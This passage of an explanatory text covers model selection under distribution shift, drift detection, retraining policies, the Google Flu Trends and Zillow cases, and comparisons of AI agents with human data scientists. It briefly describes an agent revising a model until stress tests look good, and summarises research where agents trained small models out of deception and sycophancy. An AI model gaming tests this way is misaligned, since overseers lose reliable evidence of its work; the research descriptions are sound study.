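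One apparent improvement is to hold out whole sources, as the agent in the forum task held out whole rules. A company with four clinics could train on three and validate on the fourth, holding out each clinic in turn.

In November 2026, Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether this leads to better choices. Each task offered 64 combinations of settings for an image classifier. Zaveri's rule kept the 16 with the best ordinary validation scores, then chose the one with the highest value of

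$$\bar{A}-s,$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average accuracy on the held-out sources and $s$ is the standard deviation between them. The rule therefore favours settings that work about equally well everywhere. Zaveri developed it on two datasets, fixed it, and then applied it to two new ones, with images from four wildlife camera locations and ten car interiors.

Across these 14 targets, the rule did better than ordinary validation by an average of 0.097 percentage points (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960), giving the two datasets equal weight. It did better on five targets and worse on nine, with results ranging from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one car. All 14 chosen settings had a better value of $\bar{A}-s$ than the ordinary choice, so the rule found settings that looked more robust on the old sources. Zaveri concludes that the results show neither that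 the two approaches are equivalent nor that holding out sources generally fails.

Ordinary validation may also have left little room for improvement. On the two development datasets, where Zaveri measured all 64 combinations on every target, ordinary validation scores had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with target accuracy. The combination with the best validation score was on average 0.9 points less accurate on the target than the most accurate of the 64.

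Validation rankings match deployment rankings much better on some tasks than on others. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (September 2026), Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues repeatedly trained sets of 48 neural networks on biological data and compared their rankings in validation and deployment. The rank correlation was 0.44 to 0.77 for predicting molecular properties, even when the new molecules differed from the old ones. It was 0.19 for predicting the effects of unfamiliar drugs, and 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks.

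The protein task with the correlation of −0.10 shows why a validation ranking may not hold in deployment. Every protein variant in deployment was fitter than the fittest one in the training data, so the models had to predict values higher than any they had seen. The best networks for this were typically four times as wide as those that validation selected and used about twice the learning rate. Their advantage could not show up in validation because the validation data came from the training range.

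Nagarsekar and colleagues devised a measure based on the strength of a trained network's internal activity, hoping it would help them choose better models. On most tasks, the measure was related to the generalisation gap, the amount by which loss rises from training to deployment. But a network with a smaller gap can still have a higher deployment loss. For example, a network with a training loss of 5 and a gap of 1 has a deployment loss of 6, while one with a training loss of 2 and a gap of 3 has a deployment loss of 5. On one protein task, the measure seemed to beat validation in all 20 repetitions, but typically by choosing networks that had collapsed and gave nearly the same prediction for every protein. On the other protein task, combining the measure with the validation score led to significantly worse choices than using the validation score alone.

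Kutlusan and Li's searches suggest that smaller misrankings are common. They ran six searches over settings such as the learning rate, each time choosing the setting with the best validation score. In five of the six, a different setting was better on at least one test set. They caution that this does not show that choosing by validation score measurably hurt performance. In one search on polyps, the chosen setting also had the best average across the outside test sets, at 0.757 against 0.744 for the next best. Where it lost on individual sets, the gap was smaller than the 0.013 difference between two runs of the same setting. With several test sets and noisy scores, some other setting will often score higher on one of them by chance.

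The choice between types of model had larger consequences. For breast ultrasound, Kutlusan and Li compared two networks trained from scratch, called U-Nets, with a foundation model that they adapted to the task:

| Model | Validation | First outside hospital dataset | Second outside hospital dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual U-Net | 0.824 | 0.646 | 0.598 |
| Plain U-Net | 0.818 | 0.655 | 0.632 |
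| Adapted foundation model | 0.803 | 0.713 | 0.705 |

An automated search would have chosen the residual U-Net, which did worst on both outside datasets. The models' ranking on the validation set is uncertain because the set had only 54 images and each score comes from a single run. The foundation model's lead on the outside datasets is much larger than the variation between runs.

The severity of the shift also matters. On seven engineering datasets, Lawal and colleagues tuned methods that predict a range of likely values. When the new cases overlapped with the old ones, improvements from tuning on the old data predicted improvements on the new. But the two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.04, when the old data contained few or no similar cases, as with concrete older than any tested specimen.

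### Searches that overfit the validation data

A search can choose the wrong model even if nothing has shifted. Every validation score contains some luck, and a method with many versions has many chances to be lucky. Suppose the clinic compares two methods on 200 validation records. One has a single version, which is right about 83% of future appointments. The other has 100 versions, each right about 80% of them. The validation accuracy of each of these versions varies around 80% with a standard deviation of

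$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{200}}\approx 2.8\text{ points}.$$

If the versions' scores vary independently, the best of the 100 will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

| Method | Versions tried | Best validation accuracy | Accuracy on future appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better method | 1 | 83% | 83% |
| Worse method | 100 | 87% | 80% |

The search picks the worse method. In practice, the effect is smaller because versions of the same method make many of the same errors. A larger validation set also reduces the effect. With 20,000 records, the best of the 100 versions would reach only about 80.7%, and the search would almost certainly pick the better method.

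Cawley and Talbot analysed this kind of overfitting in 2010. Nagarsekar and colleagues treat it as separate from the failures caused by shift, and the two problems also need different remedies. Testing on fresh data from the old population would show that the chosen model's accuracy is 80% rather than 87%, but not that a model depends on the bus or works badly for older patients, because those faults matter little until the population changes.

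Researchers can make the same mistake when they choose a rule for selecting models. In a later analysis, Zaveri compared ten such rules, chose the one that did best on three datasets, and applied it to a fourth, repeating the process so that each dataset was held out once. The chosen rules averaged 0.4 points below ordinary validation. Four datasets are too few to identify the cause, but in this analysis a rule's success on three datasets was a poor guide to its performance on the fourth.

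### What the remedies assume

Importance-weighted validation chooses between models using the weights introduced earlier for estimating a model's error. In the example with two age groups, each patient of 65 or over would count 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times and each younger patient 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times. The weighted error rates are 24.8% for model A and 15.4% for model B, so the search would correctly choose B. This assumes that patients of the same age behave alike at both places, and that the old records contain enough older patients. If the branch offers free transport to everyone over 65, the weights will not account for its effect.

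A different method works when only the frequency of the outcome has changed. Let $p$ be the share of patients with flu, $t$ the share of flu cases that a model detects, and $u$ the share of other patients it correctly clears. Its accuracy is

$$tp+u(1-p).$$

A model correctly classifies a fraction $t$ of patients with flu and a fraction $u$ of patients without it, and $p$ is the fraction of patients who have flu. A model with $t=0.9$ and $u=0.7$ classifies 74% of patients correctly when $p=0.2$ and 86% when $p=0.8$. A model with $t=0.6$ and $u=0.95$ classifies 88% correctly when $p=0.2$ and 67% when $p=0.8$, so the better model depends on $p$. Under pure label shift, $t$ and $u$ stay the same, and the clinic can estimate the new $p$ without any new diagnoses.

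*Transductive Model Selection Under Prior Probability Shift* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) presents a selection method based on this idea. For each new batch of unlabelled cases, the method estimates every candidate model's accuracy and uses the model with the highest estimate. The selected models averaged 77.1% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for those chosen by ordinary validation, and the advantage grew with the size of the shift. But Volpi and colleagues created the batches by changing only the frequencies of the outcomes, so their assumption that nothing else shifts was true by design. The impossibility results for unlabelled data mean that a clinic can't generally confirm this assumption from the new inputs alone.

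Holding out whole sources requires no weights, but it assumes that the new source differs from the old ones in much the same way as they differ from each other. The company may learn little about a rural clinic from four city ones. Zaveri suggests that the approach may also disappoint because each trial model learns from one fewer source than the final model will, so the best settings may differ, and because a score based on a few sources is noisy.

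A few labels from the deployment population make most of these assumptions unnecessary. When two models give different yes-or-no predictions, exactly one is right, so only these cases help to choose between them. Suppose models A and B disagree on 20% of appointments at the new branch, and B is right in three-quarters of those cases. In 100 labelled appointments, B would be right in about 15 disagreements and A in about 5, and B would be ahead about 98% of the time. If B's error rate were only one percentage point lower than A's, instead of ten, the clinic would need roughly 8,000 appointments to be as sure.

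The labelled cases must be a random sample of those the model will be used on. The analyst should use them to compare only a handful of models, because a search over thousands would quickly overfit 100 labels. Where labels are expensive, the analyst can label only the cases on which the models disagree. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of choosing which cases to label for further training. Its method estimates which new label would most improve the model on a given set of target cases.

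Stress tests are useful when no deployment labels exist yet. D'Amour and colleagues describe tests that compare performance between groups, tests on data that differ in a known way, such as images from a new camera, and tests that check whether changing an irrelevant detail of a case changes the prediction. In the bus example, the records of a few dozen patients who take the bus but live nearby could have distinguished the three training runs. But a stress test can only find the problems its designer thought of. D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress tests were often only weakly related, so a model that passes one may well fail another.

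### Who decides what a stress test should test

Designing a stress test means deciding which behaviours matter, which depends on how people will use the model. The kidney model relied partly on the time of day of the blood tests, which reflects both hospital routine and daily variation in kidney function. Whether the model may use the timing depends largely on whether the hospital will keep its current routine. A ward manager may know of a planned change that does not appear in any record.

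Other stress tests involve a choice between goals. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model for skin conditions from different random starting points. For some skin types, accuracy varied more between copies than overall accuracy did, though chance could plausibly explain this in all but one group. If two copies are equally accurate overall, a developer can choose the one that works more evenly across skin types. But if that copy is a percentage point less accurate overall, someone responsible for the patients has to decide whether the more even performance justifies the lower accuracy.

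An agent can do much of the remaining work. It may have learned in training that medical models often fail on new cameras, and it can propose a test for this and run it on every candidate. But if it keeps revising the model until the results look good, the test becomes another validation score that the search can overfit. The people who commission the model should therefore withhold some tests from the agent.

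They may also overlook the test that matters, as specialists did when they judged health-risk algorithms by predicted costs and not by patients' illnesses.

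## Environments that change over time

A move to a new branch happens once, and someone can check the model then. A model in daily use faces a population that keeps changing, so someone has to decide repeatedly whether it still works and when to replace it.

Concept drift is a change over time in how the inputs relate to the outcome. It can be sudden, gradual or recurring. Sudden drift may occur if the clinic starts sending text reminders on 1 March and the link between waiting time and absence changes overnight. Gradual drift happens over a long period, for example as more patients start using an app to cancel. In recurring drift, an earlier relation returns, as when icy pavements keep older patients at home every winter, and a model from last January may then work better than one from last July.

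Some changes in performance are due to chance. Suppose the clinic's model is wrong about 20% of appointments. In batches of 100, the number of errors will vary around 20 with a standard deviation of 4, so a batch with 25 errors is unremarkable. Ten batches in a row with 25 errors each would be very unlikely without drift.

### A detector that watches errors

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, updates a running error rate after every outcome. If $p_i$ is the error rate over the first $i$ cases, its standard deviation is

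$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

The detector stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the point where $p_i+s_i$ was lowest. It issues a warning when $p_i+s_i$ reaches $p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$, and software can then start saving new cases to train a replacement model. It signals drift when the sum reaches $p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$.

Suppose the clinic's model has made 80 errors in 400 appointments, and $p_i+s_i$ is now at its lowest. Then $p_{\min}$ is 0.20 and $s_{\min}$ is 0.02, so the warning level is 0.24 and the drift level 0.26. The reminders start, and the model's error rate doubles to 40%:

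| Appointments since the change | Errors so far | $p_i$ | $p_i+s_i$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 of 400 | 0.200 | 0.220 | None |
| 50 | 100 of 450 | 0.222 | 0.242 | Warning |
| 100 | 120 of 500 | 0.240 | 0.259 | Warning |
| 110 | 124 of 510 | 0.243 | 0.262 | Drift |

The detector needs a little over 100 appointments to signal even this large change. It would need about 270 if the change followed 4,000 stable appointments instead of 400, because the longer history dilutes the new errors.

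A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. The trade is easiest to calculate for a simpler detector that looks at each batch of 100 appointments separately. The normal error rate is again 20%, and drift raises it to 30%:

| Errors in a batch that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 28 or more | 29 batches | 1.4 batches |
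| 32 or more | About 320 batches | 2.7 batches |

Which row is better depends on how bad a needless retraining is for the clinic compared with using a failing model for another hundred or so appointments, and the error counts don't measure that.

Celik, Singh and Vanschoren (2022) describe another drift detector, EDDM, which measures the distance between consecutive errors. It finds gradual drift better than DDM but tends to give false alarms early on. ADWIN compares the averages of two parts of a window of recent data, which takes more memory and computing time.

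### Late outcomes and unchanged inputs

The clinic learns the same day whether a patient came. A lender that makes 100 loans a week and learns after two years whether each borrower repaid would detect a change much later. If borrowers become riskier today, the lender will make about 10,400 more loans before it sees the outcome of the first loan made after the change. Missed early payments would give a hint sooner, but they are a proxy label for default. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a detector cannot count errors on them.

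Inputs are available immediately, but monitoring them can miss changes in how they relate to outcomes. Suppose a bus company cancels the route that many of the clinic's distant patients use. The same people book the same appointments, but more of them fail to arrive. A detector that compares their ages, distances and booking dates with last year's would find no change. For this reason, as Celik and colleagues point out, most methods look for drift in the model's performance. Input detectors can also raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as an influx of students whose attendance the model predicts well.

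### AutoML that repeats its own search

Classic AutoML searches for a pipeline once, on a fixed dataset. *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (Celik and Vanschoren, 2020) tested six strategies for using AutoML on data that keep arriving. It applied each strategy to three systems: Auto-sklearn, which uses Bayesian optimisation; GAMA, which evolves pipelines by altering and recombining good ones; and H2O, which searches at random and combines the resulting models. The data came in batches, usually of 1,000 cases, and the systems trained on the latest three batches. Four of the strategies updated the model only when the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) signalled a change in the data.

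| Strategy | What the system does | Large sudden drift | Large gradual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and increment | Trains its existing models further on recent data | No system fully recovered | Worked well in all three |
| Detect and retrain | Retrains the same pipelines from scratch | Worked in GAMA, failed in H2O | Worked in GAMA and Auto-sklearn |
| Detect and warm-start | Searches again from the best earlier pipelines | Worked in GAMA and H2O | Worked in GAMA, not in Auto-sklearn |
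| Detect and restart | Searches again from scratch | Worked in GAMA and Auto-sklearn | Worked in GAMA and Auto-sklearn |
| Periodic restart | Searches again at fixed intervals, without a detector | Worked in GAMA and Auto-sklearn, at a higher cost | Lagged behind the drift |
| Train once | Never updates | Failed | Performed poorly |

A fresh search did best overall when sudden and gradual drift occurred together. Starting from old pipelines probably steered Auto-sklearn's search in the wrong direction, because it uses past results to decide what to try next. On real flight-delay data with frequent drift, keeping the original pipeline and only retraining it was clearly worse than searching for a new one. But on electricity prices, an older method built for data streams beat all the AutoML systems.

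Two years later, Celik and colleagues built a system that searches among online learners, which are models that update after every case. One version lets several earlier pipelines vote, and it lost almost no accuracy at a sudden drift. Another keeps old pipelines and uses whichever has done best recently. It had the best results on electricity prices, perhaps because earlier conditions recurred. Under gradual drift, both versions did worse than ChaCha, an earlier system that tunes a single learner. Celik's system also started a new search after 50,000 cases without one, because the detector might have missed a drift.

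These experiments showed that software can detect drift and redesign its own pipeline without human help. But the systems received the true outcome right after each prediction, which is realistic for the clinic but not for the lender.

### Models that take the date into account

A model can also try to anticipate change. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, observe that the same number can mean different things at different times. A salary that counted as high 20 years ago may be ordinary today. Their method therefore adjusts each input $x$ according to the date $t$:

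$$\tilde{x}=\gamma(t)\,g_{\lambda(t)}(x)+\beta(t).$$

The term $\beta(t)$ shifts the values, $\gamma(t)$ stretches them, and the function $g$ corrects for skew in their distribution. A neural network learns all three from the training data.

On eight datasets in which the test cases came later than the training cases, the method improved a simple neural network by an average of 2.09%. When applied to a stronger network, it had the best average rank of all the methods tested, 3.50. CatBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, had the best average rank among methods with no adjustment for time, 4.375. The adjusted network beat CatBoost on five datasets, lost on two and tied on one, often by tiny margins. A well-tuned model with no such adjustment is therefore still hard to beat. Cai and Ye describe a dilemma in which a fixed model misses changes, while an adaptive one may fit a short-lived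 pattern as if it were lasting.

### How often to retrain

Retraining costs money, and in a bank or hospital somebody may have to approve each new version. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares policies for updating a model on 1.35 million loans, using those from 2010 to 2018 as the test set. Rahman and Tabassum set the cost of retraining at 5 units and the cost of recalibration at 1. Recalibration corrects the predicted probabilities but leaves the ranking of borrowers essentially unchanged. One policy recalibrated after a moderate shift in the inputs if the probabilities were also off, retrained after a severe shift, and otherwise left the model unchanged.

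| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error. The triggered policy achieved about three-fifths of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at roughly a quarter of the cost.

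Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that it was also the most stable, but the evidence for this is weak. With only nine yearly measurements, the 95% interval for its volatility runs from 0.026 to 0.069, almost the same as for yearly retraining (0.028 to 0.066). They also chose the triggers using the same years they tested them on. Low volatility isn't always good, since a model that guessed at random every year would have hardly any. The simulated lender also learns from last year's loans as soon as the new year begins, although many borrowers default later than that.

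The best retraining policy also depends on the losses from keeping an old model and the burden of replacing it. A lender that loses millions when its model ranks borrowers slightly less accurately should retrain every year, while one whose regulator takes months to approve a new model may prefer to wait. Software can find the best policy only after someone has quantified both the losses and the burden.

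### Predictions that change what they predict

Sometimes the model causes the drift. Suppose a clinic's software flags a patient as likely to miss an appointment, so a receptionist phones and the patient comes. The prediction will then look wrong in the records, and a model retrained on them may predict that similar patients will attend without a call. The receptionist then stops phoning these patients, and they go back to missing appointments.

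Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Performative Prediction* and studied what happens when developers respond by retraining repeatedly. Suppose two clinics forecast their monthly absence rate, and staff make more reminder calls when the forecast is higher. With a forecast of $f$ percent, the actual rate is $30-0.5f$ at the first clinic and $44-1.2f$ at the second, where staff react more strongly. Each month, the software uses last month's actual rate as its new forecast:

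| Month | Forecast, first clinic | Forecast, second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 22.9% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 20.1% | 24.1% |
| 6 | 19.9% | 15.0% |

A forecast of 20% would be exactly right at both clinics. At the first, each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20%, so the forecasts settle there. At the second, each retraining increases that distance by a fifth, so the forecasts swing more and more widely.

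Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ describe the shape of the loss function. For squared error in this example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the response has to be weaker than one for one. It is 0.5 at the first clinic and 1.2 at the second.

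Even a forecast that no longer changes with retraining may not be the most useful one. If the first clinic forecast a 40% absence rate, it would be badly wrong, but the extra calls would cut absences to 10%. The manager has to decide whether she wants an accurate forecast or fewer absences, and retraining optimizes only for accuracy.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used web searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lagged by about two weeks. To build the model, Google's team compared some 50 million search terms with past CDC figures and kept 45 of the terms.

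Google Flu Trends badly underestimated the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which began in spring. Google revised the model that autumn, but it then began to overestimate flu levels. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

Google's engineers blamed the overestimates in the winter of 2012–13 on heavy news coverage of flu, which led healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues objected that the estimates had also been far too high the winter before. They suspected changes to Google's own search engine, which had started suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. They also criticised the original method because, with 50 million candidate search terms and only 1,152 data points, many terms would match the flu season by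 chance. Google's team had already removed searches about high-school basketball, which is also played in winter. Google disclosed only a few of the terms it used, so outsiders could not determine how much each cause contributed.

A better forecast was possible at the time without special insight into flu. Lazer and colleagues made a forecast by projecting the CDC's delayed figures forward. Its average error was 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends, and combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.232. The information was public, so Google's larger error was mostly a failure of skill. A routine check would have exposed the problem, because the true figures arrived every week and nearly all the errors had the same sign. Google updated the model again in 2013, added CDC data in 2014 and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

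The flu outbreak in April 2009 was a harder case. An epidemiologist might have warned that a model built on winter flu would perform poorly on it, but could not have supplied the right numbers from past searches.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. An algorithm and a team of pricing analysts set its offers. Zillow Group (2021) told investors that the business relied on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. The company had aimed to keep its average return within 2 percentage points of break-even. Instead, it gained 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and later expected to lose 5% to 7%.

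In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million and expected a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the next quarter.

In October, Zillow paused buying homes, citing shortages of labour and supplies that had left it with a backlog of renovations. In November its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," he said, according to Inman (2021).

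Investors who sued the company put more of the blame on its managers. According to court rulings in a filing by Zillow Group (2026), the investors alleged that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors, and that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. They also alleged that the company cut contractors' pay and the work it gave them, which led many contractors to turn jobs down and made the backlog grow. *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Zillow agreed to the settlement in October 2026, subject to court approval. The settlement leaves the allegations unproven, but Zillow argued in court that it had first disclosed the manual increases in November 2021, which implies that it made them.

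The explanations are compatible. A backlog means homes sell later, so each forecast has to reach further into the future. The alleged increases are similar in size to the expected losses, but 7% was the maximum, and without the average nobody can calculate how much of the losses they caused. Buying homes by algorithm is also risky even without drift. Suppose two houses are each worth $300,000 and the algorithm values one at $290,000 and the other at $310,000. It is right on average, but if the owners know what their homes are worth, only the second owner will sell.

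A person probably could not have forecast house prices much better. Opendoor, a rival that stayed in the business, reported a loss of $928 million for a single quarter a year later, after mortgage rates had risen sharply. But Zillow's staff could see how many homes were waiting for builders, and its managers knew that returns had already overshot their target by a wide margin. Both were reasons to buy fewer homes until the forecasts improved. If the investors are right, the managers instead overrode the algorithm to buy more. People also decided to stop, which limited the losses.

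### Whether continual retraining makes human judgement unnecessary

A system that retrains itself continually can work without anyone watching for change when outcomes arrive quickly, conditions change slowly compared with the flow of new data, and recent cases resemble the next ones. A model that predicts missed appointments may meet all three requirements for years. The experiments with AutoML under drift support automation in such settings, where requiring a person to approve every update would mostly add delay.

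Retraining on recent data works less well when those data differ from what comes next. Suppose the clinic sees 1,000 patients a month and retrains on the latest three months. Absences normally run at 20%, but a bus strike raises them to 50% for a month. When the strike ends, the training data contain one strike month and two normal ones, so the model predicts 30% absences. Its predictions will stay too high for three months, until the strike month drops out of the training data. If the clinic double-books based on them, its waiting room will be overcrowded. A software fault that records every patient as absent for a week would do similar harm.

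A receptionist who knows about the strike can tell the clinic to leave that month out of the training data. An agent that reads the local news could do the same, so this doesn't necessarily require a person. Either could be wrong to exclude the month, for example if some patients stopped taking the bus for good and the strike month contains the first evidence of that lasting change. More outcomes from after the strike would show whether the change lasted, but the clinic has to choose its training data before it has them.

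When an unprecedented event begins, nobody has relevant records. At the start of the Covid-19 lockdowns in 2020, a clinic manager would have known that a model of visits to the building no longer applied and could have switched it off before it made any errors, but she would not have known how many patients would turn up for a video call. Either she or the software could have estimated that by counting attendance over the first hundred calls.

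## Human judgement while a model is being built

A receptionist who knows about a bus strike can help correct a model already in use, but people can also contribute while the model is being built. At the clinic, the receptionist might explain that staff fill in the "status_3" column only after a patient has failed to turn up. The manager might decide that late cancellations count as missed appointments. An analyst might suggest a new feature (an input calculated from the raw data), such as the time between booking and appointment. She might also notice that most of the model's errors fall on days when the clinic runs vaccination sessions.

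These contributions address different causes of failure:

| Contribution | Example at the clinic | Cause of failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about how the data arose | When staff fill in the "status_3" column | Missing information |
| Decisions about goals | Whether a late cancellation counts as missed | Unmade choice |
| Ideas for features | Calculating the waiting time | Usually missing skill |
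| Diagnosis of failures | Spotting the vaccination days | Missing skill, unless the records omit the sessions |

A more capable agent could calculate the waiting time and find the bad days without help. It would still need someone to explain the column and define a missed appointment. But that person could write the answers down for the agent to read, so even these contributions don't require a person to stay involved throughout the project.

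Data scientists expected to share their work with software well before agents existed. In 2019, Dakuo Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 of them at a large technology company for *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science*. The interviewees thought automation of their work was inevitable but expected human expertise to remain indispensable. Two years later, Doris Xin and colleagues interviewed AutoML users for *Whither AutoML?* and argued that designers should aim for a partnership between user and tool instead of full automation. Interviews like these record what people believe they contribute, but can't show how much worse the models would have been without their input.

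### The AgentDS competition

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with teams of people on the same prediction problems. It was published in March 2026 and later updated with newer AI models. The teams had competed over ten days in October 2025 on 17 challenges from commerce, food production, healthcare, insurance, manufacturing and retail banking. One challenge was to predict which patients would return to hospital, and another was to predict how long food would keep. Twenty-nine teams, with 80 members in total, submitted predictions. They could use any AI tools and make up to 100 submissions per challenge.

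The data were artificial. Each challenge had a main table and additional files, such as photographs, doctors' notes or PDFs. Luo and colleagues took some of the variables that influenced the outcome and hid them in the additional files. In an earlier insurance dataset built the same way, for example, important information about a property appeared only in a picture of its roof. The researchers then checked that a standard algorithm applied to the table alone did worse than a method that also used the additional files and some knowledge of the industry.

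If $n$ teams submitted to a challenge, the team in place $r$ scored

$$q=\frac{n+1-r}{n}.$$

With 20 submissions, the winner would get 1, the tenth team 0.55 and the last 0.05. A team that submitted nothing got 0. The overall score averaged these results within each industry, then across the six industries.

Claude Code, MorphMind and Julius AI attempted every challenge without human help. All three agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and had ten minutes per challenge. Luo and colleagues also asked five language models to write a single program for each challenge, with no chance to run and improve it.

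| Entrant | Overall score | Place among the 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.860 | 1st |
| MorphMind | 0.510 | 9th |
| Claude Code | 0.458 | 10th |
| GPT-5.5, single program | 0.415 | 11th |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single program | 0.391 | 11th |
| Julius AI | 0.382 | 11th |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, single program | 0.325 | 11th |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single program | 0.216 | 14th |
| GPT-4o, single program | 0.183 | 14th |
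| Median team | 0.156 | 15th |

Several entrants have the same rank because Luo and colleagues compared each one separately with the teams. Julius AI did slightly worse than a single program generated by the same language model, so being able to run and revise code did not guarantee a better result.

The agents mostly applied standard methods to the main table and made poor use of the other files, especially images. The teams' reports describe what people did differently. In the healthcare challenges, several teams compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges and calculated how stable those signs were over time. Others added lending rules to the bank models. Some teams found that the elaborate features an AI suggested lowered their validation scores. Several had started with fully autonomous agents but gave them up, preferring to diagnose problems themselves and let the AI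 write the code.

Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential, and describe the teams' medical features as knowledge that the data cannot reveal. That is true for an AutoML program given only a table, but a language model's training data almost certainly includes the normal range for heart rate, so an agent that fails to use it lacks skill. The competition also fixed the target and the measure of success in advance, and experts confirmed that the documentation was sufficient. AgentDS therefore mainly tests ideas for features and diagnosis. It provides little evidence about facts that only a receptionist knows or decisions that only a manager can make.

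### What AgentDS cannot separate

The agents had at most 170 minutes for all 17 challenges, while the teams had ten days. MLE-bench, by comparison, normally allows an agent 24 hours for one competition. Some of the teams' lead may therefore come from having more time rather than from judgement.

Every team also used AI, so Luo and colleagues' claim that people and AI together outperform either alone was tested only against agents alone. Even that comparison doesn't isolate the human contribution. Isolating it would require the same agent to work for the same ten days with and without a person.

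The teams also had feedback from the test data. They received a score after each submission and could try again up to 100 times. Some chose a model with a slightly lower validation score because a gap between the other candidates' validation and test scores suggested overfitting. Luo and colleagues count this as human judgement beyond validation scores. The choice was sensible, but it depended on test scores, and a clinic choosing a model for next year's patients has no scores from those patients.

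The agents ranked higher than the quality of their predictions would suggest, because teams scored zero on every challenge they skipped. If every team had entered every challenge, the average score would have been about 0.52. The median was 0.156, which means that many teams skipped most of the challenges. MorphMind attempted all 17, and its score of 0.510 puts it near the middle of the teams that submitted to a typical challenge. Two of the researchers are affiliated with MorphMind's developer, which is a reason for caution when comparing the three tools.

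Finally, the data was designed so that industry knowledge would help. The gap between agents and teams could be smaller on an ordinary customer table, where a standard method may capture most of the pattern, or larger where the records are messier than any artificial dataset. Newer models have also appeared since. When writing a single program, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.183, while GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 0.415.

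### Agents with a score to improve

The case for automation is much stronger when software can measure success. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives models and skilled people the same tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Building a pipeline for a fixed target and validation score is this kind of work.

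An experiment at Anthropic compared agents' research ideas with those of specialists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could read one another's results.

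The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method closed:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

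For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%. The agents' methods also improved results on unseen benchmarks and on larger models.

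Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers submitted an idea once and never saw a result, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 scored attempts. A second comparison is more informative about human judgement. Chen and colleagues started 30 new agent runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups performed about equally well, so the human ideas gave the agents no measurable advantage, even though the agents could improve or abandon them.

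*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had already found that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. That problem also has a measurable score.

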